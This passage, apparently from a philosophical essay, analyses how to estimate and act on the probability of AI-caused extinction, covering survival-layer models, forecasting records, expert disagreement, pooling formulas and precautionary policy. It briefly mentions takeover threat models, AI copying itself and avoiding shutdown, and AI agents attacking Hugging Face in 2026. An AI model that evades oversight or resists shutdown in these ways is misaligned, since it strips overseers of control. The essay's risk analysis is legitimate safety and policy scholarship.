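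People who use this method can also overrule its result. One reader of AI as Normal Technology estimated probabilities for five steps, including whether anyone builds powerful agents, whether alignment fails and whether friendly AI systems prevent a takeover, and multiplied them to get about 1%. The reader then lowered this to perhaps one in 10,000, partly because predictions of doom resemble those of apocalyptic cults. None of the five components supported this roughly hundredfold reduction.

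### Four safeguards

A philosophical model shows in more detail what the component method can do. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways humanity could survive. They identify four, and treat them as layers of protection:

- **Technical plateau:** Scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** Humanity bans research into extremely powerful AI.
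- **Alignment:** Extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** People can reliably detect and disable systems that would destroy humanity.

Doom occurs only if all four layers fail. Its probability is the chance that the first layer fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on through the fourth. If each layer has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have, the probability of doom is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. The table gives this and other results for different views of how likely each layer is to work if the earlier ones have failed.

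| View | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Probability of doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Hopeful about alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Hopeful about a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's and the strong optimist's estimates for each layer differ only by a factor of nine, but multiplying across the layers makes the pessimist's answer 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge this, but think the model still supports a probability of at least 5%, arguing that each layer faces serious obstacles. A ban, for example, would need the agreement of countries that all stand to gain from AI, and oversight would have to work almost perfectly for a very long time.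 Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of protecting humanity must still be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work to keep the probability of doom at 5% or below.

That is a useful check on optimists who haven't examined their confidence, but it doesn't show that the confidence is unreasonable. The 5% also depends partly on the model's definitions. "Doom" includes a drastic fall in population and a loss of human autonomy as well as extinction, and the period is a few thousand years. A 1% risk per century would add up to about 26% over 3,000 years. The model's results therefore aren't directly comparable with estimates of extinction by 2100.

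The 6.25% is also hard for regulators to use because it already includes a 50% chance that humanity will ban the dangerous research if it proves feasible. If a ban were ruled out, the same assumptions would give 12.5%, which is the figure that matters to a government deciding whether to support one. One reader of AI as Normal Technology makes the same point with an asteroid on course for Earth. If people were sure to divert it, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the mission for that reason. With AI, it is hard even to define "doing nothing", because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product.

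### Survival routes nobody has listed

*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) accepts the formula but argues that someone who knows nothing about the four layers should not put 50% on each. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which would work only if that AI were aligned. Suppose two kinds of oversight seem equally promising, and only one relies on aligned AI. If alignment has failed, that kind is unavailable, so the chance that oversight works falls from 50% to 25%. The probability of doom is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 9.4%, up from 6.25% with 50% on each layer. If a third, equally promising kind works by banning the research, it too will have failed by the time oversight is needed. The chance that oversight works then falls to about 17%, and the probability of doom rises to 10.4%.

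These refinements use the Principle of Insufficient Reason, as Grossi admits, and as usual with that principle, the answer depends on how many possibilities someone lists, in this case kinds of oversight. If the list included enough kinds that have already failed, the answer would approach 12.5%. Still, all these figures are within a factor of two of one another, which is a small difference compared with those in the table.

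Survival routes missing from the list could have a much larger effect. Cappelen and colleagues suggest adding a fifth layer for "other survival stories". If this layer has a 50% chance of working, the probability of doom falls from 6.25% to about 3.1%. If it contains four separate routes, each with a 50% chance, the probability falls to 0.39%. Nobody knows how many routes are missing, so Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for giving the fifth layer a number, or even a range, and that the same is probably true of doom itself.

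The conclusion that this comes close to pure Knightian uncertainty is too strong, because an additional way to survive can't make doom more likely if the other four figures are correct. Someone who accepts those figures therefore has an upper limit of 6.25% on the probability of doom, however many routes to survival are missing. Grossi could answer that the four figures aren't secure either. In one of his scenarios, an alarming accident leads governments to ban AI research, but powerful AI arrives anyway by improving itself, and the methods for controlling it are out of date because the research stopped. The attempted ban has then weakened oversight, which is another of the safeguards. This is a good reason to doubt the figures, though a forecaster who thinks of the scenario can allow for it when she estimates how likely oversight is to work after a failed ban.

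In a commentary on the same model, the philosopher Leonard Dung is more hopeful, though he agrees that the model may leave out ways to survive. For example, many superhuman systems with bad goals might keep one another in check, so that none could destroy humanity even if people could no longer switch them off. This could be called a kind of oversight, but the estimate would still miss it if nobody considered it when judging the chance that oversight works. A list of survival routes therefore tends to overstate the danger and gives an upper limit. Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI instead lists ways to be destroyed, and such a list gives a lower limit because it tends to leave out dangers. Dung proposes using both kinds of list to find a range, which would narrow as people worked through more scenarios.

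He adds that if the lower limit were above the upper one, at least one of them must be wrong. This has arguably happened already. Carlsmith's estimate was 5% by 2070, while the strong optimist's upper limit is 0.01% over thousands of years. The test shows that they can't both be right, but not which to revise. Dung's method produces a range for anyone who can fill in the probabilities, but people who fill in different probabilities may still get different ranges.

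Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, also think analysts should collect scenarios, and should do so before estimating any numbers. They argue that AI presents a deeper problem than Knightian uncertainty because nobody can list everything that might go wrong. Analysts who rely on experience will tend to assume that the worst disaster so far is the worst possible. They propose that one team write detailed stories of catastrophes that haven't happened, and that a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. An agency would publish the results, and the process would start again with a new story.

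American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. A government programme asked them to estimate their losses if a car bomb containing 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta, with a light wind from the south-west. But the insurers mainly had to estimate the cost of the attack, and they know a lot about property values and medical bills. An underwriter estimating the probability of an AI takeover would have no such knowledge to draw on.

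Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that if the imagined catastrophe never happens, the estimates can't be checked against reality. When they allow for this in their mathematical model, they assume that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject this assumption, since people who share a bias will all err in the same direction. Listing scenarios first is still sensible because it can reveal dangers that a single question about extinction would miss. Details such as where the scenario could have been stopped are also useful, even if the probability is worthless.

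### What the track records show

Since the essay appeared, more forecasts can be checked against results. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and experts 24.6%. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of happening by then and experts 8.6%. Forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and far more capture of carbon dioxide from the air than the world achieved.

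Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended existing trends. Narayanan and Kapoor had advised anyone who used the tournament's extinction figures to prefer the superforecasters', because earlier research had found that specialists forecast less well. The new results give little support to that advice, but they don't support preferring the AI experts' higher figures either, since people who did well on the short-range questions were no more or less worried about extinction than people who did badly.

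The economic and scientific forecasts of the past two years show a similar pattern. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts somewhat less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054, but it did so less than two years after the survey.

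Some forecasts were much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the top FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasts for several other tests were also close, although the median for one test of hacking skills was 20 percentage points too low. Most forecasters also expected AI to have little effect on national income and employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. So people can forecast some aspects of AI well over a year or so, especially when a trend continues, but they did much worse when progress sped up.

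AI systems have become excellent at forecasting things other than AI catastrophe. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a team of the best bots by 20 points per question. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that by the summer of 2026 the lead was 0.26 points, too small to distinguish from luck. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, notes that on 20 August a bot was leading the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to humans and machines.

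Good forecasts are therefore about to become easy to get, but a forecast of extinction would still lack evidence. Forecasting skill doesn't always carry over, even to questions that look similar. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier, AI forecasters were significantly worse at predicting how one event would change the chance of another than at predicting whether something would happen. He also calls AI progress an anomaly, because methods that work well in other fields keep producing forecasts that are too slow. In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the seven Millennium Prize problems that year, and it solved one in September.

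These records are still relevant to the extinction estimates, because each estimate depends partly on how soon powerful AI will arrive. The superforecasters' low figure rested partly on doubts that it would arrive soon, and those doubts were apparently too strong. But their estimates stayed well below those of the AI experts even when the institute told both groups to assume that such AI would arrive. The remaining disagreement is about what powerful AI would do and whether people could control it. Correct forecasts about test scores, revenue or elections, however many, would not show who is right about that.

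### Unreliable estimates and restrictive policy

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the trigger condition seems to be met, at least under reading (d), and an advocate of Gardiner's principle could cite their essay in support of strong precautions. But Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject policies that restrict AI development.

One argument is that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Another is that restrictions do harm and affect some people more than others, such as those who benefit from openly released models. They also reject multiplying a small, unsupported probability by an enormous loss, which they compare to Pascal's argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. Finally, they think restrictions would probably make extinction more likely, though they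 leave the argument for this to a later essay. They say governments should instead choose policies that suit a range of estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible".

One reader of AI as Normal Technology replied that if nobody can tell how likely extinction is, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would increase the risk. The reader added that if policies should help when the risk is negligible, they should surely also help when it is high.

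The first part of this reply is a convincing objection to the claim about restrictions, at least until someone gives an argument for that claim. People can sometimes judge that a policy raises a risk without knowing how large the risk is, but they need a reason, and any such reason would be the kind of evidence about AI that the essay finds lacking. The second part is about a choice that the essay doesn't defend. Suppose a licensing rule costs $1 billion a year and its only benefit is to make extinction less likely. It isn't worth having if the risk is negligible, so it fails Narayanan and Kapoor's test, even if the risk could also be 10%. Applying their test means evaluating policies at the low end of the range of possible risks, and applying maxmin often means using the high end, but not knowing the probability is no reason to prefer either.

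Their other reasons don't depend on any estimate, so they can consistently accept the trigger condition and still oppose restrictions. A narrowed precautionary principle also requires a credible threat and precautions that sacrifice relatively little of what people care about. They could deny both, since they compare AI extinction with an alien invasion and think restrictions would mean giving up a lot. But the principle about controversial beliefs is very demanding, and Tokson objects that, taken seriously, it would invalidate a great many existing laws.

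Tokson has the opposite difficulty, because he recommends maximin for AI on the ground that its risks are uncertain but also defends the estimates of those risks. He relies on a survey in which, he says, a majority of AI experts gave human extinction or something equivalent at least a 10% chance. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, a majority did so on at most one version of the question, but the main problem would remain even if the majority were larger. If regulators can use the 10% figure, they can calculate expected values and don't need maximin, but if they can't use it, it is poor evidence that the danger is substantial.

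Tokson could avoid this problem by arguing that the estimates are good enough to show that the threat is credible, but too rough to settle how much precaution is worth its cost. That would fit his own description of them as best guesses in conditions of great uncertainty. It would satisfy Gardiner's wording of the trigger condition, but not a strict reading of Sunstein's. He could then no longer use the 10% to show how large the danger is.

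He may not need maximin. The law he had in mind was a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. A measure that modest could be worth its cost even if the probability of catastrophe were far below 10%.

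## Whether disagreement among experts is itself enough

Even a government that trusted every published estimate of AI extinction risk would face a range from below 0.01% to 99% or more. Someone who wants to invoke a narrowed precautionary principle might argue that this spread alone shows that no probability can be assigned. They could mean that a probability is missing whenever the parties to a decision can't agree on it, which is reading (f). Or they could mean that the disagreement is evidence for reading (c), that the data don't single out one number.

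### Disagreement as the missing probability

Based on reading (f), the argument goes as follows:

1. A government can assign a probability to a catastrophe only if the parties to the decision can agree on one.
2. The parties to decisions about AI cannot agree on one.
3. Therefore no government can assign a probability to an AI catastrophe.

The first premise resembles the RAND definition of deep uncertainty, under which disagreement alone is enough. It also has some appeal on grounds of fairness, because an official who picks one expert's figure imposes it on everyone, including people with good reasons to prefer another.

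But the premise implies that one party can eliminate a probability just by rejecting it. Suppose decades of medical records show that a solvent damages the livers of about 3% of the workers who use it, and the manufacturer refuses to accept any figure above 0.1%. The parties can't agree, but nobody would conclude that the risk no longer has a probability. The premise also implies that the manufacturer could restore the probability by changing its mind, even if nobody had learned anything new about the solvent.

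Defenders can answer that only reasonable and well-informed parties count, which excludes the manufacturer, who is ignoring the records. With AI, though, they would have to show that the people who put the probability of catastrophe at 0.01% and those who put it at 99% are all reasonable. The obvious way to do this is to show that the evidence permits both figures. But then they are relying on reading (c), and the disagreement matters only as evidence for it.

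### Disagreement as evidence

The argument for reading (c) has different premises:

1. Careful, well-informed people have considered much the same evidence about AI and arrived at very different probabilities.
2. If the evidence singled out one probability, most of them would have arrived somewhere near it.
3. Therefore the evidence probably does not single out one probability.

This is a better argument, but it works only if nothing else explains the disagreement. People who answered different questions or read different arguments would also give different numbers.

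*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann. If two rational Bayesians start from the same probabilities, and their rationality and current probabilities are common knowledge between them, then their current probabilities must be equal. Ideal forecasters who still disagree after comparing numbers must therefore have started from different probabilities. Followers of Savage allow different starting probabilities, so they would accept this conclusion. But real forecasters are not ideal, and one of them may simply have reasoned badly.

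Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, criticises the view that equally capable people with the same evidence must split the difference between their opinions. On that view, only the distribution of opinion matters, even if one person has judged the evidence correctly and the other hasn't. Kelly thinks the original evidence still counts. A regulator who agrees with him can't infer that 0.01% and 99% are both defensible estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe merely because experts hold them, and has to examine the reasons for each.

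Even if the argument succeeds, it supports maximin only when the defensible figures lie on both sides of the break-even probability. An opponent can reply that the regulator can combine the figures into one, however far apart they are.

### Pooling four estimates

Pooling means combining several people's probabilities by a formula. Suppose a regulator consults four experts, who put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.38%, 3% and 99%, which is roughly the spread of published estimates. She has no reason to trust any of them more than the others.

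The arithmetic mean of the four figures is about 26%. She could instead take the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so the experts' odds are about 0.0001, 0.0038, 0.031 and 99. Their product is about 0.0000012, and its fourth root is about 0.033, which corresponds to a probability of about 3%. The median, halfway between the two middle estimates, is about 1.7%.

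In the earlier example of an AI project, catastrophe was worth −1000 and holding back was worth 0. Suppose proceeding safely is now worth 100 instead of 10. The expected value of proceeding is then 100 − 1100*p*, so the break-even probability of catastrophe is about 9%.

| Pooling formula | Pooled probability | Expected value of proceeding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 25.6% | −182 | hold back |
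| Geometric mean of odds | 3.2% | +65 | proceed |
| Median | 1.7% | +81 | proceed |

The same four opinions support opposite decisions, depending on the formula. But with the original gain of 10, the break-even probability is about 1%, and all three formulas favour holding back.

The choice of experts matters as much as the choice of formula. The expert at 99% accounts for nearly all of the arithmetic mean. Without that expert, the mean would be 1.1% and the regulator would proceed. The geometric mean of odds is more sensitive to very low figures. Without the expert at 0.01%, it would give about 18% and the regulator would hold back. If that expert had said exactly zero, the geometric mean would be zero whatever the other three said.

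### Whether any formula is justified

In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List conclude that averaging probabilities can be justified as a procedure but not as a way of forming accurate beliefs. Averaging gives each expert an equal say, much as a vote does. They think geometric pooling and a related multiplicative method can be better justified, but which of the two is right depends on the information behind the opinions.

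The right way to combine forecasts depends on whether they rest on the same evidence. If two forecasters both start at 1% and move to 3% after reading the same report, the combined figure should be 3%. If they instead read separate reports based on independent evidence, the combined figure should be about 8.7%, higher than either forecaster's own, because both reports count. With AI, nobody knows how far the forecasters are relying on the same few arguments.

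*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends using the arithmetic mean in cases such as when one expert says 1% and another says 10%. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives about 3.2%. The arithmetic mean is clearly right when exactly one expert is correct and each is equally likely to be right. Suppose one engineer gives a bridge a 50% chance of collapsing today and another gives it one in a trillion. Anyone who thought the first engineer might well be right would stay off the bridge, but the geometric mean of odds is about one in a million, which would make it look safe to cross.

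The geometric mean of odds has tended to be more accurate on ordinary forecasting questions, where each person often knows something the others don't. AI extinction seems more like the bridge example, because much of the disagreement is about which picture of powerful AI is correct. That favours the arithmetic mean, but only if the regulator thinks the expert who said 99% is as likely to be right as each of the others.

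Both formulas also have odd consequences. Elkin and Wheeler's *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities* describes two meteorologists who put the chance of rain tomorrow at 40% and 55%. They put the chance that a biased coin lands heads at 20% and 60%, respectively, but agree that the coin has no bearing on the weather. Averaging their probabilities for each combination of coin and weather gives a 47.5% chance of rain overall, but about 51% if the coin lands heads. Someone who adopted the averaged opinion would have a reason to pay to see the toss, although both experts think this would be a waste of money.

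Geometric pooling avoids that problem in this case but can create another. Suppose two experts both give catastrophe a 10% chance. One gives great prosperity 80% and stagnation 10%, and the other gives prosperity 10% and stagnation 80%. If the regulator takes the geometric mean for each of the three outcomes and rescales the results to add up to 100%, catastrophe gets 15%, even though both experts gave it 10%.

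A regulator could also give more weight to experts who do well on test questions. Resources' *Respectability looming for expert judgment* reports that weighting experts by performance improved results in a comparison covering 62 studies. For AI catastrophe, it is hard to know what the test questions should be. Accuracy on short-range questions was unrelated to how worried the 2022 tournament's participants were, so giving the more accurate participants more weight would probably have done little to narrow the spread of views.

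Pooling therefore gives the regulator a number, but one that is no better supported than the estimates that went into it. If her decision depends on which pooling formula she chooses, an opponent can dispute the formula instead of the probability.

### Keeping the opinions apart

Granger Morgan has spent much of his career interviewing experts to help with public decisions. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, he advises showing the range of their judgements in most cases rather than pooling them. When experts use very different models of the science, he writes, the combined result "may not adequately represent anyone's judgment". For example, none of the regulator's four experts is within 20 percentage points of her combined figure of 26%. David Keith, who worked with Morgan on climate, argued in 1996 that the proportion of experts who hold a view does not measure how likely the view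 is to be correct.

Martin Peterson criticizes precautionary decision rules and thinks precaution is better understood as guidance on what to believe. Part of that guidance is his ecumenical principle, that a precautionary assessment should consider all expert views, not only those of the most prominent experts. He worried that a probability pooled from experts' estimates would look more precise than it was, so he stated the principle in terms of beliefs rather than probabilities. Officials may believe anything that at least some experts believe.

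Elkin (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, objects that this lets officials take one expert's side and ignore the rest. He would have them keep every expert's probability. If two equally reliable doctors put the chance that a treatment works at 30% and 90%, the average of 60% suggests that the evidence favours the treatment and hides how far apart the doctors are. Keeping every probability avoids these mistakes. It also solves the problem of the meteorologists, since each expert's opinion still treats the coin as irrelevant.

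The official still needs a rule for acting on the set, and Elkin suggests two. Under maxmin, the regulator with four experts holds back, because the expected value of proceeding is −989 at a probability of 99%. The other rule permits an option only if it has the highest expected value according to every expert. Proceeding is best according to three of the regulator's experts and holding back is best according to the fourth, so this rule permits neither. It can reassure a regulator whose experts agree on what to do, but it doesn't help one who has to act while they disagree.

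### Whether experts should move towards each other

Many philosophers think people should change their minds in response to disagreement. If two equally capable people have the same evidence and reach different conclusions, at least one has probably made a mistake, and neither has special reason to think it was the other. On the equal-weight view, each should move halfway towards the other's conclusion. If AI experts all did this, the disagreement might disappear.

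Some supporters of this view recommend suspending judgement instead. Elkin and Wheeler point out that this can't mean adopting a probability of 50%. If one forecaster gives rain an 80% chance and another 90%, it would be foolish for both to switch to 50%, because they agree that rain is much more likely than not. It would be absurd for experts who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01% and 3% to do the same. But Elkin and Wheeler also think that discovering a disagreement should sometimes make people less certain, and that people can express this uncertainty with a set of probabilities but not with an average. And an expert who disagrees with nine others may have good reason to adopt their view while they keep it unchanged.

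A regulator would learn very little from convergence of this kind. If every expert moved to 10% out of respect for the others, reading (f) would no longer apply, but the evidence about AI would not have changed. Roger Cooke, who develops formal methods for collecting expert opinion, argues that agreement can't be the goal of such methods, because experts come to agree through scientific research. Convergence would be more informative if it came after experts had examined one another's reasons.

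### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute arranged such an exchange in April and May 2023. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the exchange, which involved 11 people who were sceptical about the danger from AI and 11 who were concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by people in the effective altruism movement, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

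Everyone forecast the same event, an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, which the researchers defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussions didn't cause all of this small movement. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

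The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair, the answer would on average narrow the gap between them only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points.

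The groups hardly differed on whether powerful AI would arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI able to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields would exist by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. When the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included severe declines in population or well-being as well as extinction, the medians were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned.

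Collaborations between opponents fairly often change few minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of researchers in other projects of this kind. When asked whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, about 34% reported some change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

### What causes the disagreement

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper on a popular podcast's debates about AI risk, sorts the speakers' premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral. Only some of these are relevant to the trigger condition. People can settle what counts as doom by agreeing on a definition, and they can disagree about how bad extinction would be while agreeing on its probability.

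Published estimates differ partly because forecasters answer different questions and, as *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* explained, partly because they make different allowances for gaps in their own models. Better questions can remove much of this variation, so it does not support the trigger condition. But the participants in the 2023 study all forecast the same event, and their medians still differed by nearly 20 percentage points.

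Growiec and Prettner conclude from Field's survey that experts disagree partly because some of them don't know the arguments. Reading and discussion can fix this too. Field's evidence is limited, however, because most of the safety researchers in his sample came from a single fellowship programme, which may attract people who are already worried. Unfamiliarity also can't explain much of the gap in the 2023 study, because both groups could summarise each other's arguments well.

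Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of that gap to broader differences in worldview. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, so they thought humanity was unlikely to go extinct quickly. The concerned participants started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. They were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted evidence of dangerous behaviour in real systems.

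This is the best support for reading (c), because evidence about AI doesn't determine which comparison a forecaster should begin with. But later evidence can still favour one worldview over another. Forecasts that assumed slow change have done badly on AI progress since 2022, although fast progress doesn't show that extinction would be fast or likely. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest studying whether people who trust long theoretical arguments make better or worse forecasts on other subjects. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face should also matter to sceptics who were waiting for a real demonstration of harmful behaviour, even though the agents weren't seeking lasting power.

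Loyalty may also contribute to the disagreement. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The researchers think this is mainly because participants would assume their peers had learned something important. People may also simply adopt the opinions of those around them. AI as Normal Technology suggests that a high estimate has become a way to show commitment in AI safety circles. To the extent that this is true, the disagreement is poor evidence about what the data support, because the experts haven't reached their opinions independently.

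The 2023 study still makes the argument from disagreement stronger than the published estimates alone do, because it largely ruled out two ordinary explanations, that people were answering different questions or were unfamiliar with the arguments. It shows that informed people can remain far apart after long discussion, but not how common such disagreement is, because the researchers chose the participants for their disagreement.

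### A few extreme voices

A regulator who keeps every expert's probability and follows maxmin gives great power to the most worried expert. If 999 experts said 0.01% and one said 99%, she would have to hold back. She could discard the highest and lowest figures, but doing so may by itself determine the decision. With her original four experts, it would leave 0.38% and 3%, and proceeding has a positive expected value at both. The European Commission's requirement that a scientific minority be credible and reputable is a better filter, because it doesn't exclude people merely for having unusual opinions.

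This objection is less serious for AI than it seems, because the disagreement isn't limited to a few extremes. According to AI as Normal Technology, the middle half of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament put extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. That range includes the 9% break-even probability, even though it excludes the highest and lowest quarters of the experts' estimates. But three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less, so a regulator who trusted only them could proceed without worrying much about how to combine their figures.

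### Manufactured and hidden dissent

Tobacco companies spent decades encouraging doubt about the link between smoking and cancer to delay regulation. If disagreement triggered precaution, a company would instead have an incentive to make experts appear to agree. It could discourage its staff from publishing their estimates, or pay for a panel of experts who all thought the danger was negligible. Campaigners for precaution would benefit from keeping a dispute going after the evidence had settled it.

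The government can't solve this by excluding every expert whose opinion serves somebody's interests. *Structured expert judgment* (2015) points out that any expert's view will suit some of the people affected by a decision and harm others. Many of the people who know most about advanced AI also work for the companies that build it or for organisations that campaign about its dangers.

Careful interviews can help. Morgan chooses experts to cover all the main schools of thought, since he isn't trying to count how many people hold each view. He often brings a junior colleague who has reviewed the literature but has no reputation in the field to defend. If an expert's answer conflicts with published work, the colleague mentions it, and the expert either changes the answer or explains why the work is unreliable. Someone who had invented an objection would find this difficult. The method works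 less well for AI catastrophe, because there are few measurements to check an expert's answers against. But the government can at least see the reasons behind each number, so it needn't rely on the mere existence of a dispute.

### The comparison with climate tipping points

Climate scientists have dealt with wide disagreement without giving up probabilities. One of Morgan's examples is a 2007 study in which Kirsten Zickfeld and colleagues interviewed 12 specialists about the chance that climate change would collapse the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north. Assuming 4°C of warming by 2100, eight gave a probability clearly above zero of triggering a collapse, and three put it above 40%. The researchers reported the range of opinion instead of reducing it to one number.

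A critic of the trigger condition could ask why AI should be different from ocean currents. The comparison does show that a regulator can use a range when experts disagree, but she has less reason to trust the limits of a range for AI. Morgan warns that on many subjects some people are knowledgeable but nobody can predict well, and that this is a greater worry when the outcome depends on individual and social behaviour than when predictions rest on well-tested scientific models. Ocean currents are a physical system, whereas an AI catastrophe depends partly on what companies and governments will do.

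Experts also tend to be overconfident. Morgan cites 21 studies, covering more than 10,000 questions, in which people usually gave ranges that were too narrow. If individual AI forecasters do the same, their ranges will exclude possibilities they shouldn't. Collecting many opinions reduces this problem, but only if the forecasters don't make the same mistakes.

### Disagreement as a reason not to restrict

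Narayanan and Kapoor draw the opposite conclusion from the disagreement. Their argument about the proper limits of government has these steps:

1. A liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.
2. The belief that AI has a substantial chance of causing human extinction is such a belief, as the disagreement among experts suggests.
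3. Therefore the state should not restrict AI on the basis of that belief.

The first premise is most attractive when a policy burdens some people much more than others, as a ban on openly released models would. The people it burdens most could fairly ask why someone else's guess should count for more than their own.

But the belief that AI is safe enough is just as controversial. If the government lets a dangerous project proceed, the people who reasonably expect a catastrophe have to live with the risk. Defenders of the argument can reply that a state has to justify the restrictions it imposes, not the activities it permits. That is a sensible default when an activity affects only those who choose it, but it is much less convincing when the activity may kill others. Few people would let a factory store an untested explosive beside a school while reasonable chemists still disagreed about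 the chance of an accident.

An advocate of precaution could also avoid relying on any estimate and say only that informed people disagree widely and that nobody has shown the danger to be small. Many people on both sides could accept this. But to justify a restriction on that basis, she needs a rule such as maximin, and reasonable people reject maximin too, so the controversy moves from the probability to the rule.

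A more promising reply is that people who disagree about the probability may still agree about a policy. Several sceptics in the 2023 study found their own low estimates worrying. One said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance. A government could adopt measures that both groups support without deciding which is right.

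Whether the two groups can agree on a safeguard despite their different probabilities depends on its cost. Suppose a safeguard would certainly prevent a catastrophe whose damage everyone puts at $100 trillion. Its expected value is $120 billion at the sceptics' final median of 0.12%, and $20 trillion at the concerned group's 20%. Both groups should accept it if it costs $50 billion. If it costs $1 trillion, only the concerned group should, so their disagreement about the probability matters again.
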